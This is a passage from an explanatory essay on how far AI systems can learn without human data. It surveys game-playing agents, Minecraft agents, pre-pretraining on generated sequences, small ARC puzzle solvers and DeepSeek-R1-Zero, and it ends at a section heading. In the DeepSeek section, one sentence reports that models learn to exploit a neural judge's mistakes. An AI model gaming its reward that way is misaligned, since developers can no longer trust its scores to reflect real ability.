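For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate amateur games for three days. They then tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on. The imitator picked the professional's move 54.3% of the time, against 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network. AlphaGo Zero's network was better at predicting the winner, with an average squared error of 0.177 against the imitator's 0.207. Calling every game even would score 0.25. In the paper's main text, the comparison of winner predictions is reversed, but these figures come from its table. The imitator played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours.

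So the network that was better at predicting human moves had learned less about what wins. This supports both the mild version of the cap described earlier, that pure imitation eventually reaches a limit, and Sutton's complaint that predicting a person's next move is different from predicting what will happen.

Silver and colleagues conclude that learning from scratch takes "just a few more hours to train". That is fair as a measure of elapsed time, but it leaves out the computing needed to generate the games. At a steady rate, AlphaGo Zero would have played about 1.6 million games in its first 24 hours. If a game lasts 200 moves, 1,600 simulations per move would require about 500 billion network evaluations. The imitator had no games to generate. If it took as many training steps as AlphaGo Zero did in three days, it trained on about 1.4 billion positions. Training on one position takes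 roughly as much computing as three evaluations, so the imitator's whole training would have taken the equivalent of about 4 billion evaluations. On this rough count, human games reduced the computing needed to reach the imitator's level by a factor of about 100. The true factor may be lower, because AlphaGo Zero may have overtaken the imitator well before 24 hours.

AlphaGo Master is the nearest test of the strong version of the cap, that a human start does lasting harm. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017, so its human start didn't keep it at a human level. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with a network twice as deep as the first version's and 40 days of training on 29 million games, then beat Master 89–11. Zero's Elo rating was 5,185 and Master's was 4,858. The result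 is consistent with a cap, but the human games may have had little to do with the difference, because Master also relied on board features that programmers had chosen by hand, and DeepMind did not report training the two for the same time at the same size.

In 2018 DeepMind extended the method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. One algorithm learned all three games from their rules and self-play. After about four hours of chess training, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program that judged positions using methods from human experts. During those hours, 5,000 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, generated games in parallel. DeepMind published no version of AlphaZero that started from human chess games, so the experiment shows that human games are unnecessary in chess but doesn't measure how much training they would have saved.

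### StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a video game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, without seeing the whole map. It is much harder to explore than Go. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) estimates that a player has about 10<sup>26</sup> possible actions at each step, and a game involves thousands of actions. In 2019 the paper's program, AlphaStar, placed above 99.8% of ranked human players.

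AlphaStar used human data throughout its training. It first learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games, all by people in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of human players. It then trained for 44 days in a league of agents that played one another, including some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. All of these agents began as imitators of human play (Google DeepMind, 2019). During this stage, the program was penalised for departing from the behaviour it had learned from people. In some games it also received extra reward for following a strategy sampled from a human game, such as the order in which a player had made the first 20 buildings and units.

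Vinyals and colleagues tested how much each of these uses of human data mattered, with a smaller version of the system that played one match-up on one map for at most 10 billion steps:

| How the agent used human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from the imitated behaviour | 1,400 |
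| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0 and the easiest opponent built into the game is rated 418. The agent that learned from scratch was therefore worse than an opponent meant for beginners. Taken literally, the ratings imply the agent would beat the full version about once in 3,000 games.

Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of exploration. An agent that has learned to win with ground troops will use aircraft badly at first and lose, so reinforcement learning discourages aircraft before the agent can discover how good they are. The agent would have to take thousands of correct actions before it benefited from aircraft, and random variation will almost never produce them. From human games, it can learn that the strategy exists and roughly how to carry it out.

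The differences between the rows are evidence against the idea that a system needs human data only to get started. Adding reinforcement learning to imitation raised the rating by just 84 points. Keeping the agent close to human play added 380 more, and using the sampled strategies added another 140. The agent that used human data only as a starting point presumably lost much of the variety it had learned from people and had no good way to recover it. In this experiment, staying close to human play improved performance, which is the opposite of what the strong version of the cap predicts. The test was short, though, and a longer run or a better method of exploration might have changed the order.

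OpenAI Five, a system that played the team game Dota 2, suggests that such complexity doesn't always require demonstrations. It learned by self-play from random weights, without human games, and in 2019 it beat a professional team that had won the world championship. According to OpenAI, it trained for ten months and played the equivalent of about 45,000 years of Dota. Vinyals and colleagues report that it beat 99.4% of online players, but they also note that people designed its rewards by hand, simplified some of the rules, limited the choice of characters and programmed certain decisions directly. The rewards gave partial credit long before a win, as a curriculum does. OpenAI Five therefore replaced human data partly with computing power and partly with human design. These two systems alone don't show how well each would have done in the other's game.

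### Minecraft with human players

Minecraft is a game set in a randomly generated world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to chop wood, use it to make planks, a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used internet videos to train an AI to play Minecraft. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so the OpenAI team paid people to play while a program recorded their keys and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, and it identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. This network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video with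 actions, and a second network learned to imitate the labelled play. Training the second network took about nine days on 720 graphics processors (GPUs).

The imitator could chop trees and craft simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After reinforcement learning, it could make diamond tools, which no computer agent had done before.

Baker and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone could not have reached this point using a mouse and keyboard. Even when an agent is facing a tree, getting one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions. If the agent chooses at random and attacks half the time, its chance of attacking 60 times in a row is 1 in 2<sup>60</sup>, about one in a billion billion. As with the 50-token answer, imitation solves the problem by making the whole sequence probable before the first reward.

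### Minecraft from scratch

Three years later, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reported that DreamerV3 had collected diamonds without any human data. DreamerV3 has three networks. The first, the world model, learns to predict what the agent will observe and what reward it will get after each action. The second chooses actions, and the third estimates how much reward will follow. The agent collects experience in the real game, but the network that chooses actions practises on sequences of about 16 steps that the world model generates.

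All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play at 20 steps a second. Each run used one GPU for nine days. Three other reinforcement learning methods given the same budget found none. When Hafner and colleagues removed different learning signals across 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on predicting rewards. This supports the point that experience contains far more information than reward does.

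VPT used 6,480 GPU-days on its imitation stage, about 700 times the nine or so that DreamerV3 used in total, but this gap doesn't show that using human data takes more compute, because DreamerV3 had an easier version of the game. It could craft an item with a single command, whereas VPT had to drag objects around a menu with a mouse. The researchers also shortened the time needed to break a block, because they considered it infeasible for an agent that acts partly at random to learn to hold a button for hundreds of steps. That change removed the obstacle that had made imitation necessary for VPT. VPT also learned a wide range of ordinary play and used an older model of GPU.

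The rewards contained human knowledge too. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023), an earlier version of the work, lists 12 items, from a log to a diamond, that each earned one point the first time the agent obtained them. Someone who knew how to reach a diamond wrote that list. It didn't tell the agent how to obtain any of the items, but it made the search much easier than a single reward for a diamond would have. Even so, by the end of training the agent obtained diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

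Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that DreamerV3 needs about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, whereas experts take 20 to 30 minutes. The nine days include all of DreamerV3's learning, but the experts had already learned the game, so the comparison is weak evidence of how quickly people learn it.

### Dreamer 4 and the return to recordings

AlphaGo and VPT began with imitation, and later systems achieved similar feats without it. But the next system in the Dreamer series went back to human data, so this history doesn't clearly show that researchers can discard human data once their algorithms improve.

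Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 only on 2,541 hours of recordings of the paid players from the VPT project, with no contact with the game. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict how the screen changes after each action, then learned to imitate the players, and finally practised by reinforcement learning inside its own simulation. The researchers ruled out contact with the game because robotics has a similar constraint. Letting a half-trained robot experiment can be dangerous or slow, but engineers can record people at work.

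Dreamer 4 had to use the mouse and keyboard, and it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long episodes. Its success rate was higher than DreamerV3's, but its episodes were twice as long and its controls much harder, so comparing the two rates doesn't measure the effect of human data.

The comparisons within the Dreamer 4 experiment are fairer. All the agents played under the same conditions:

- The best VPT agent trained only by imitation, on the labelled online video, made sticks in 53% of episodes but rarely got further.
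- Gemma 3, a model pretrained on general images and text and then fine-tuned on the recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An imitator trained on the same recordings from random weights did worse.
- Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes.

General human data therefore helped with Minecraft, but learning to predict 2,541 hours of Minecraft video helped more, even before practice in simulation began. Here too, practice improved an agent that had started from human play. It raised the success rate further, with the largest gains on the hardest items, and made the agent faster.

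Recordings of people playing also show both how people behave and how the game responds, and Dreamer 4 used both kinds of information. Recordings of a machine could show how the game responds equally well, provided the machine played well enough to reach the iron and the diamonds. Human data is valuable partly because people have already reached these interesting parts of the game. A random player would keep failing to chop down trees, so a world model trained on its recordings would get no data about furnaces.

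This second kind of knowledge requires few labelled actions. Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all the video but gave it the recorded actions for only 100 hours of it. On both of their measures of prediction quality, the model achieved at least 85% of the benefit of having every action. A future system might therefore learn mostly from ordinary video, but it would still depend on human data, because most of what people film shows people doing things.

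### Adaptive Agent

The systems above each mastered one game, or learned each game separately. A general intelligence would have to handle tasks it had never practised. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023) is the best-known attempt to produce this ability from scratch in a simulated world.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning in a 3D environment that could generate an enormous number of tasks. A task might require it to make a certain object by bringing two others together, without revealing which two. The agent had several attempts at each task and could remember the earlier ones. To do well, it had to use its first attempts to learn how the task worked and its later ones to apply what it had learned. An automatic curriculum chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent's current ability.

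After training the agent, the researchers fixed its weights and gave it new tasks they had designed by hand. It adapted within minutes, about as quickly as human players did. It had therefore learned how to learn, with no human demonstrations in its training. The largest versions began by imitating a smaller agent, but that agent had also learned from reward.

This is better evidence for learning from scratch than a victory at Go, because Chollet defines intelligence in terms of how quickly a system learns new skills. But the new tasks used the same kinds of objects, goals and rules as the training tasks. The agent had no language, and nothing in its world resembled arithmetic or a legal dispute. The people who designed the task generator had also chosen what kind of adaptability to reward. The result fits the "easy paths" hypothesis within one carefully designed world, but it doesn't show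 whether such a world could be rich enough to produce general intelligence.

### The size of the speed-up

The figures can be set side by side, though few of them measure the same thing:

| System | Human data | Experience or computing | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | About 100,000 games | Several months of training | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | None | 29 million games in 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
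| AlphaZero, 2018 | None | Four hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating games | Overtook Stockfish at chess |
| AlphaStar, 2019 | 971,000 games | 44 days, with 32 TPUs for each of 12 agents | Above 99.8% of ranked players |
| AlphaStar's small test version | None | At most 10 billion steps | Below the easiest built-in opponent |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | None | Ten months, or 45,000 years of play | Beat professionals at a simplified Dota 2 |
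| VPT, 2022 | About 70,000 hours of video and 1,962 hours with recorded actions | 720 GPUs for nine days, then reinforcement learning | Made diamond tools |
| Adaptive Agent, 2023 | None | Billions of steps across generated tasks | Adapted to new tasks about as fast as people |
| DreamerV3, 2025 | None | 100 million steps, with one GPU for nine days | Diamonds in 0.4% of episodes, with easier controls |
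| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,541 hours of play | No contact with the game, 256 to 1,024 TPUs | Diamonds in 0.7% of episodes |

Only Go allows a rough estimate of C<sub>0</sub>/C<sub>H</sub>, the amount of training needed without human data divided by the amount needed with it. The ratio is about 100 at the level that imitation reached. Above that level, imitation alone is not enough, so the comparison must be with a program like AlphaGo Master, and DeepMind did not publish how much training that program needed. In StarCraft II the ratio is unknown because the agent without human data never reached a useful level. The experiment shows only that 10 billion steps of that particular method were too few. In Minecraft, a proper estimate would require training the same algorithm with the same controls, once with recordings and once without.

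The ratio also depends on the algorithm. A method that explores better reduces C<sub>0</sub> but may leave C<sub>H</sub> almost unchanged. A ratio of 100 for Go in 2017 is therefore no guide to the ratio for general intelligence, which could be far smaller or larger.

### What games supply

Self-taught systems have succeeded in games because games have features that most human work lacks, including exact rules. AlphaGo Zero could run 1,600 simulations before every move because its programmers had given it a perfect simulator, which always produced the correct next position. Vinyals and colleagues avoided this kind of search in StarCraft II because the available models of the game were imperfect. DreamerV3 shows that an agent can learn its own simulator, but it still needed a real game in which to test its predictions. To simulate a negotiation, an agent would need a model of the other side,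 and the easiest way to build one is to learn from records of how people negotiate.

Games also provide a clear score. A program can determine who won at Go, but nobody has a program that can score a history book or a proposed tax law. The usual substitute is human judgement, which brings human data back in through the reward. Another advantage of Go is that the best move against a perfect opponent doesn't depend on human custom. In cooperative games such as Hanabi and Overcooked, and in the negotiations of Diplomacy, a good move depends on what human partners will understand.

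Finally, games are quick and safe to repeat. If people had played AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games one after another, at an hour each, they would have needed about 3,300 years. A computer can run many games of Go at once, each faster than any human could play. It can't speed up a clinical trial or a school year in the same way, and there each attempt takes months and a bad policy harms someone. In such settings, a learner without human data would have to learn from far fewer attempts than any of these systems had, or find a simulation realistic enough for its skills to carry over.

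## Experiments that replace human text with generated data

Go programs can generate their own practice games, but there is no simulator for English. Researchers have therefore tried a more modest substitution, in which they train a language model on sequences generated by a short program, such as strings of brackets, before training it on text. They call this stage pre-pretraining, and it appeals to them partly because the supply of human text is finite. The sequences contain no words or facts and, unlike synthetic text, they don't come from a model trained on human writing. If training on them helps, a model can learn some of what it normally learns from human text from another source.

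### Brackets and cellular automata

A program can generate a string of brackets by repeatedly choosing at random whether to open a new bracket or close one that is still open. With two kinds of bracket, it might produce ([()][]). In the nested version, called k-Dyck after its k kinds of bracket, each closing bracket must match the most recent one that is still open, so after ([() the next closing bracket must be square. With 128 kinds, a model that ignored the earlier brackets would have to guess among 128 closing brackets. To predict the right one, it has to look back past the completed pairs to the most recent open bracket. English has similar dependencies. In "The keys to the old cabinet are missing", the verb agrees with "keys", not with the nearer noun. Several studies use a looser version, k-Shuffle Dyck, in which pairs may cross, as in ([)].

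A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once, each according to the cells around it. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) start with a 12-by-12 grid and randomly assign each cell one of ten states. The rule is a small neural network with random weights that takes the 3-by-3 block around a cell and outputs that cell's next state. They apply the rule repeatedly and write out the successive grids, with each 2-by-2 patch as one token. Each grid takes 36 patch tokens and two markers, so a sequence of 2,048 tokens holds about 53 grids. Some rules soon freeze the grid or make it repeat. To remove these sequences, the researchers compress each one with gzip, a file compressor, and discard any that shrinks by more than half.

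Every sequence has its own rule. Under one rule, for example, each cell copies its left-hand neighbour, so the whole pattern slides to the right. A model could infer this rule from the first few grids and predict the rest, but the rule would be useless for the next sequence. Training therefore favours a general ability to infer a rule from the examples at hand. Language models use a similar ability to carry out an unfamiliar task after a user gives them three examples.

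### Evidence that generated data saves text

Lee and colleagues trained models on 164 million automaton tokens and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. They measured perplexity, where a score of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Training on automata first lowered perplexity by up to 6% in the main experiments. A model with 3 billion weights also learned up to 1.6 times faster, needing about 61 billion tokens to match one trained on 98 billion without the automata.

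Lee and colleagues also compared the automaton model with one whose first stage used 1.6 billion tokens of good web text, almost ten times as many as the automaton model's first stage. The automaton model still ended with 5% lower perplexity. They suggest that much of the value of text for training lies in its structure rather than its meaning. The benefits for reasoning were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share that a model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

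*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of simple programs, including ones that sort a list, merge two lists or delete repeated symbols. Models first trained on a small amount of data from these programs needed 55% of the usual English text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same error as ordinary models. In separate tests on very small models, different programs improved different skills. Training on bracket sequences raised accuracy from 10% to 98% at retrieving one value from a list of 30 pairs, while training on a one-dimensional automaton helped with addition. Shuffling the symbols within each sequence removed the benefit, so it must have come from the patterns and not just from extra training.

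The largest test so far is by Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. They trained models with 500 million to 7 billion weights and scored them on ten benchmarks of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. Some models first trained for 500 steps, or about a billion tokens, on strings of brackets whose pairs cross. At the three smaller sizes, this raised the average score by 0.8, 1.4 and 1.3 points. Models that trained on extra text for the same 500 steps gained almost nothing.

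In a longer run with 3 billion weights, the model that started with brackets averaged 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the ordinary model averaged 62.0 after 84 billion. A billion tokens of brackets therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens of text. At 7 billion weights, the average gain fell to 0.6 points but remained positive throughout training.

Yamaguchi and colleagues found little evidence that brackets help because they resemble grammar, as earlier researchers had thought. On a test that asks a model to pick the grammatical sentence from a pair, scores rose and fell without a clear pattern. The models did get better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. The team concludes that the useful skill is finding a particular item far back in the context. Training on automata, which requires the same skill because a cell's next state depends on the same place in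 the previous grid, produced a similar gain. Deleting repeated symbols requires only a running record of which symbols have appeared, and training on that task lowered the average score by 7.2 points. But Jiang and colleagues had found the same kind of task helpful for predicting both English and code, so the explanation may be incomplete.

The benefit of the brackets also depended on the text that followed. On a mixture consisting mostly of web pages, they raised the average score of a 3-billion-weight model by 1.9 points. When the researchers increased the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17%, the gain was 2.0 points. When they removed the web pages, leaving only code and mathematics, it fell to 0.2. In this experiment the brackets helped the model learn from web text but did not replace it. The benchmarks may exaggerate the drop, since they mostly test everyday English, which is scarce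 in code and mathematics. When Lee, Jiang and their colleagues measured how well models predicted code and mathematics, they did find savings.

Training on bracket sequences can even help a network recognise photographs. In *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 1% of an image classifier's training budget on bracket sequences before showing it any pictures. Its accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, a benefit they equate to 28% of the image data. They also used a formula to set the starting weights, imitating a pattern found in trained networks. This required no data and gained 1.2 points, about 70% of the gain from brackets. Better starting weights may therefore provide much of the benefit that researchers attribute to generated data.

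### The case against pre-pretraining

In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test. They fixed the total compute and checked whether using some of it on generated data was ever better than using it all on text. They tried brackets, automata and a task of looking up names and values, usually giving them 1% or 5% of the compute. None of these significantly improved the prediction of text. This was true when text was plentiful and when they trained a model with 881 million weights on 50 billion tokens, far more than usual for its size.

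Even when Stern and colleagues allowed only 100 million tokens of text, rereading that text worked better than every kind of generated data. However, the shortage was fairly mild. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the budget of 10<sup>18</sup> operations would let a model of 600 million weights read the text about three times. Stern and colleagues cite earlier work which found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, so their experiment stopped before repetition loses its value and a substitute would be most useful.

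They attribute the earlier successes partly to initialization, the choice of random starting weights. They repeated one of the automaton experiments with a model of 400 million weights. The original set-up drew the numbers that represent each token from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the automata lowered perplexity by 5.4%. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 lowered the ordinary model's perplexity by 9% without the automata, and adding them then made no detectable difference.

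Jiang and colleagues had tested a related explanation. They shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer, which kept their sizes but destroyed their arrangement, and the benefit fell sharply. This is good evidence that the arrangement matters, but it doesn't show how well an ordinary model would do with better starting weights, which is the comparison Stern and colleagues made.

Added computing also explains part of the benefit. Many studies keep the amount of text fixed and add generated data, so the model that gets the generated data also gets more training. Stern and colleagues ran this kind of comparison too, using a model with 336 million weights and the best starting weights they could find for each method. Brackets and automata still helped when the model had 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, roughly the amount of language a person may learn from, but the benefit was gone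 by a billion tokens. A model can therefore learn something useful from generated data, but in this experiment it could learn the same thing from a moderate amount of text.

Stern and colleagues also found that models begin to forget the generated data as soon as they move on to text, as shown by an immediate rise in their error when predicting it. This rise might reflect lost familiarity with bracket symbols rather than loss of the underlying skill. In response, the team points to models that started with computer code, which also got worse at code even though much of its vocabulary occurs in ordinary text.

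Forgetting could explain why the benefit fades as the amount of text grows, but it is probably not the whole explanation. The team prevented forgetting by putting generated data into 5% of every batch, and this did not significantly improve the prediction of text. They had not tuned those runs, so a better mixture might still help.

### What the two autumn papers leave unresolved

Yamaguchi's team published in September 2026 and Stern's in October. Their experiments differ in several ways that could affect the result:

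| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 7 billion weights | 881 million weights |
| Most text | 100 billion tokens | 50 billion tokens |
| Main measure | Average score on ten benchmarks | Error in predicting text |
| Starting weights | One method throughout | Several methods compared, then the best one |
| Computing for generated data | Added to the text budget | Taken from the text budget in the main tests |

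Extra computation cannot explain the September result, since training on one billion tokens of brackets reduced the text needed by at least 21 billion tokens. Initialization might explain it, since Yamaguchi's team did not test whether better starting weights would let the ordinary model catch up. Their extra-text comparison may also have been too weak, because they restarted the optimiser, the part of the training procedure that keeps a running record of recent updates, between the extra text and the main text. Stern's team found that this kind of restart harms a model trained on text in both stages.

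On the other hand, Stern's models may have been too small to show the effect. Yamaguchi's longest run with 7 billion weights used about 12 times as much computing as Stern's largest run, estimated as weights times tokens. But Stern's team fitted curves to results at three smaller budgets and found no sign that generated data becomes more valuable with scale. They also found no consistent benefit in benchmark scores, so the choice of measure is unlikely to account for all of the disagreement. Settling the disagreement would require repeating the run with 3 billion weights from well-chosen starting weights and reporting both measures.

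*Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, partly supports both sides. Models trained first on music, artificial grammars or automata predicted text better than models that started from random weights. But training on extra text was more efficient, and the improvement did not carry over reliably to tests of linguistic ability.

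All the language models in these experiments trained on human text after the generated data, and in most of the runs human text made up at least 95% of the training. Even in the most favourable result, the model needed 55% of the original English text. The experiments therefore measure how much generated data can reduce the need for human text, but cannot show whether a model could do without it. Lee and colleagues hope that future models will do all their pretraining on generated data and then learn meanings from a small, carefully chosen set of texts, but they have not tested this.

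### Training on random programs alone

A few researchers have trained sequence predictors without human text and tested them on human text. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) observes that a model learns nothing from random characters, but that passing those characters through a computation produces patterns. He therefore used small neural networks with random weights to turn noise into sequences of 512 characters, sometimes passing the output through further networks. He then trained a language-model architecture on about 20 million of these sequences.

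The theory behind this method concerns a mixture of many programs. Let w be the weight that the mixture gives to a certain program, p(x) the probability that this program produces a text x, and m(x) the probability that the whole mixture gives to x. Since the program is part of the mixture, m(x) is at least w × p(x). Taking logarithms gives

−log<sub>2</sub> m(x) ≤ −log<sub>2</sub> p(x) + log<sub>2</sub>(1/w).

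The left side is the mixture's total error on the text, in bits. It exceeds the error of the correct program by at most log<sub>2</sub>(1/w), however long the text is. If w is 1 in 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>, the excess is at most a million bits. A predictor trained on a broad enough mixture could therefore learn to predict almost any source, given enough data from it. For English, though, that data would be English text, so the theorem doesn't remove the need for human records.

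In practice, Bloem's model predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code much better than chance before training on any of them. It also beat a simple statistical model that counts which characters follow one another in the same passage. Larger versions did better on these texts. When Bloem then trained the model on Wikipedia or the Linux source code, it learned faster than one that started with random weights but ended at about the same level. The model also failed at some very simple tasks, such as predicting six random bits followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem acknowledges that his method only approximates the theory.

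*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev et al., 2026) lets the system choose its own programs. Two networks start from random weights. A generator writes short programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation, and a learner trains to predict their output. The generator learns by reinforcement, and it receives a high reward when a program's output would change the learner's weights in the directions they have already been changing. Output that the learner has mastered causes almost no change, and noise causes changes in unrelated directions, so neither receives a high reward. Rewarding difficulty would fail because a program that prints random bytes is very hard to predict but teaches the learner nothing.

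As the researchers used more computing power on this process, the learner's error fell steadily on web text, photographs, speech, music and DNA, although it had trained on none of them. Training on randomly drawn programs led to much slower progress. By round 512, the generator had written a program for the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Drawing programs at random would have taken more than 53,000 rounds on average to produce one. The learner also picked up new tasks from examples, without any change to its weights. It became almost perfect at reversing strings, and it learned to add after about eight examples.

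These models had fewer than 25 million weights, so the result may not hold at the size of a modern language model. The researchers used some web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate, though never to train the weights. On text and code, a hand-designed generator of grammar-like sequences did better than self-play.

Cowsik and colleagues distinguish two things a model learns from natural data. "Universal" structure, such as copying, counting and nesting, occurs in many kinds of data, and a system can discover it through computation alone. "Contingent" information consists of facts about a particular world, such as that Paris is the capital of France, which a model cannot learn through self-play. If general intelligence consists mainly of universal structure, a system could develop it first and learn the facts later. But everyday reasoning about people and institutions may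 depend on so many facts that a system could not develop it separately from them. These experiments are too small to test this possibility.

### Puzzle solvers that never read text

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, is meant to measure reasoning that depends very little on stored knowledge. In its first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "move every object one cell to the right", and apply it to a new grid.

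In *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, Liao and Gu (2025) built CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights. It starts from random weights for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. The method assumes that the shortest description of the puzzle is likely to contain the right rule. The network turns random noise into a complete set of grids, including the missing answer. Training reduces the total information needed to specify the noise and correct the network's errors in the visible grids. If the objects move one cell to the right in every visible pair, encoding that rule once takes less information than encoding each grid separately, and the same rule then fills in the missing grid.

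CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version, ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the 2025 contest, calls its generalisation remarkable for such a small network. An ordinary image network trained under the same restriction solved 0.75%. Much of the difference came from human design. Liao and Gu built CompressARC so that rotating, reflecting or recolouring a puzzle changes the network's answer in the same way. They also gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the public training puzzles to improve the design but not to train the weights.

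*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduces the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million weights. The model drafts an answer and revises it up to 16 times, updating a set of numbers that serve as working notes before each revision. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of most language models at the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The model trained on puzzles and their correct answers, with no text. People had made the puzzles, so it still learned from human data.

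Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 solver with no neural network. AlexNot searches for a short program that explains the example grids, guided by pattern-matchers for simple concepts. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 per puzzle. It has no pretrained weights, but its creators supplied the concepts, so it relies on human design instead of human data.

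Language models have since done much better. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, according to an ARC Prize result that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

| System | What it learned from | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC, 2025 | Only the puzzle being solved | 20% | – |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 2025 | Puzzles with answers | 45% | 8% |
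| AlexNot, 2026 | Only the puzzle being solved, using built-in concepts | – | 13.33% |
| Best language-model score that Liao and Gu cite, from 2024 | Internet text and further training | 87.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 2026 | Human data and reinforcement learning | – | 95.8% |

The scores come from different sets of puzzles, and the systems used very different amounts of computing, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of human data. Nobody has given a text-free solver anything close to the computing power of a leading language model. But the small solvers can solve some unfamiliar reasoning problems without being trained on any text.

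The puzzles also favour solvers with human knowledge. Their designers restricted the rules to what psychologists call core knowledge, concepts such as objects, movement and number that nearly all people share. A language model can pick up these concepts from text, whereas CompressARC and AlexNot have some of them built in by hand. A system that learned entirely from its own experience would have to discover them, and might settle on others that work equally well in its own world but poorly on puzzles made by people.

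## Reinforcement learning experiments on language models

The small puzzle solvers can reason a little without training on text, but developers build the strongest reasoning models by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained base model. When a program checks the answers, researchers call this step reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The models improve without copying worked solutions, so they can appear to have taught themselves to reason, but how far that is true depends on how much of the ability the base model already had.

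### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to write long chains of reasoning in a stage of reinforcement learning that gave it no solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, coding or logic. A program rewarded each answer for being correct and for keeping to a set format. It checked correctness by comparing the final result with a known one or by running the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network as the judge, because models learn to exploit such a judge's mistakes.

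Let r be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, leaving the format reward aside. Each answer's score is

A = (r − the group's mean) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Training raises the probability of tokens in answers with positive scores and lowers it for tokens in answers with negative scores. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, it scores about 3.87. If none is right, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. The method therefore needs a base model that already answers correctly some of the time.

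DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, and the model produced about 5.3 million answers in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the first version of the paper gave the final figure as 71.0%. Its answers grew much longer, and words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became frequent after about 8,000 steps. The researchers may have contributed to the increase in "wait", since they doubled the limit on answer length at step 8,200, when accuracy and answer length both jumped.

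### The base behind the "Zero"

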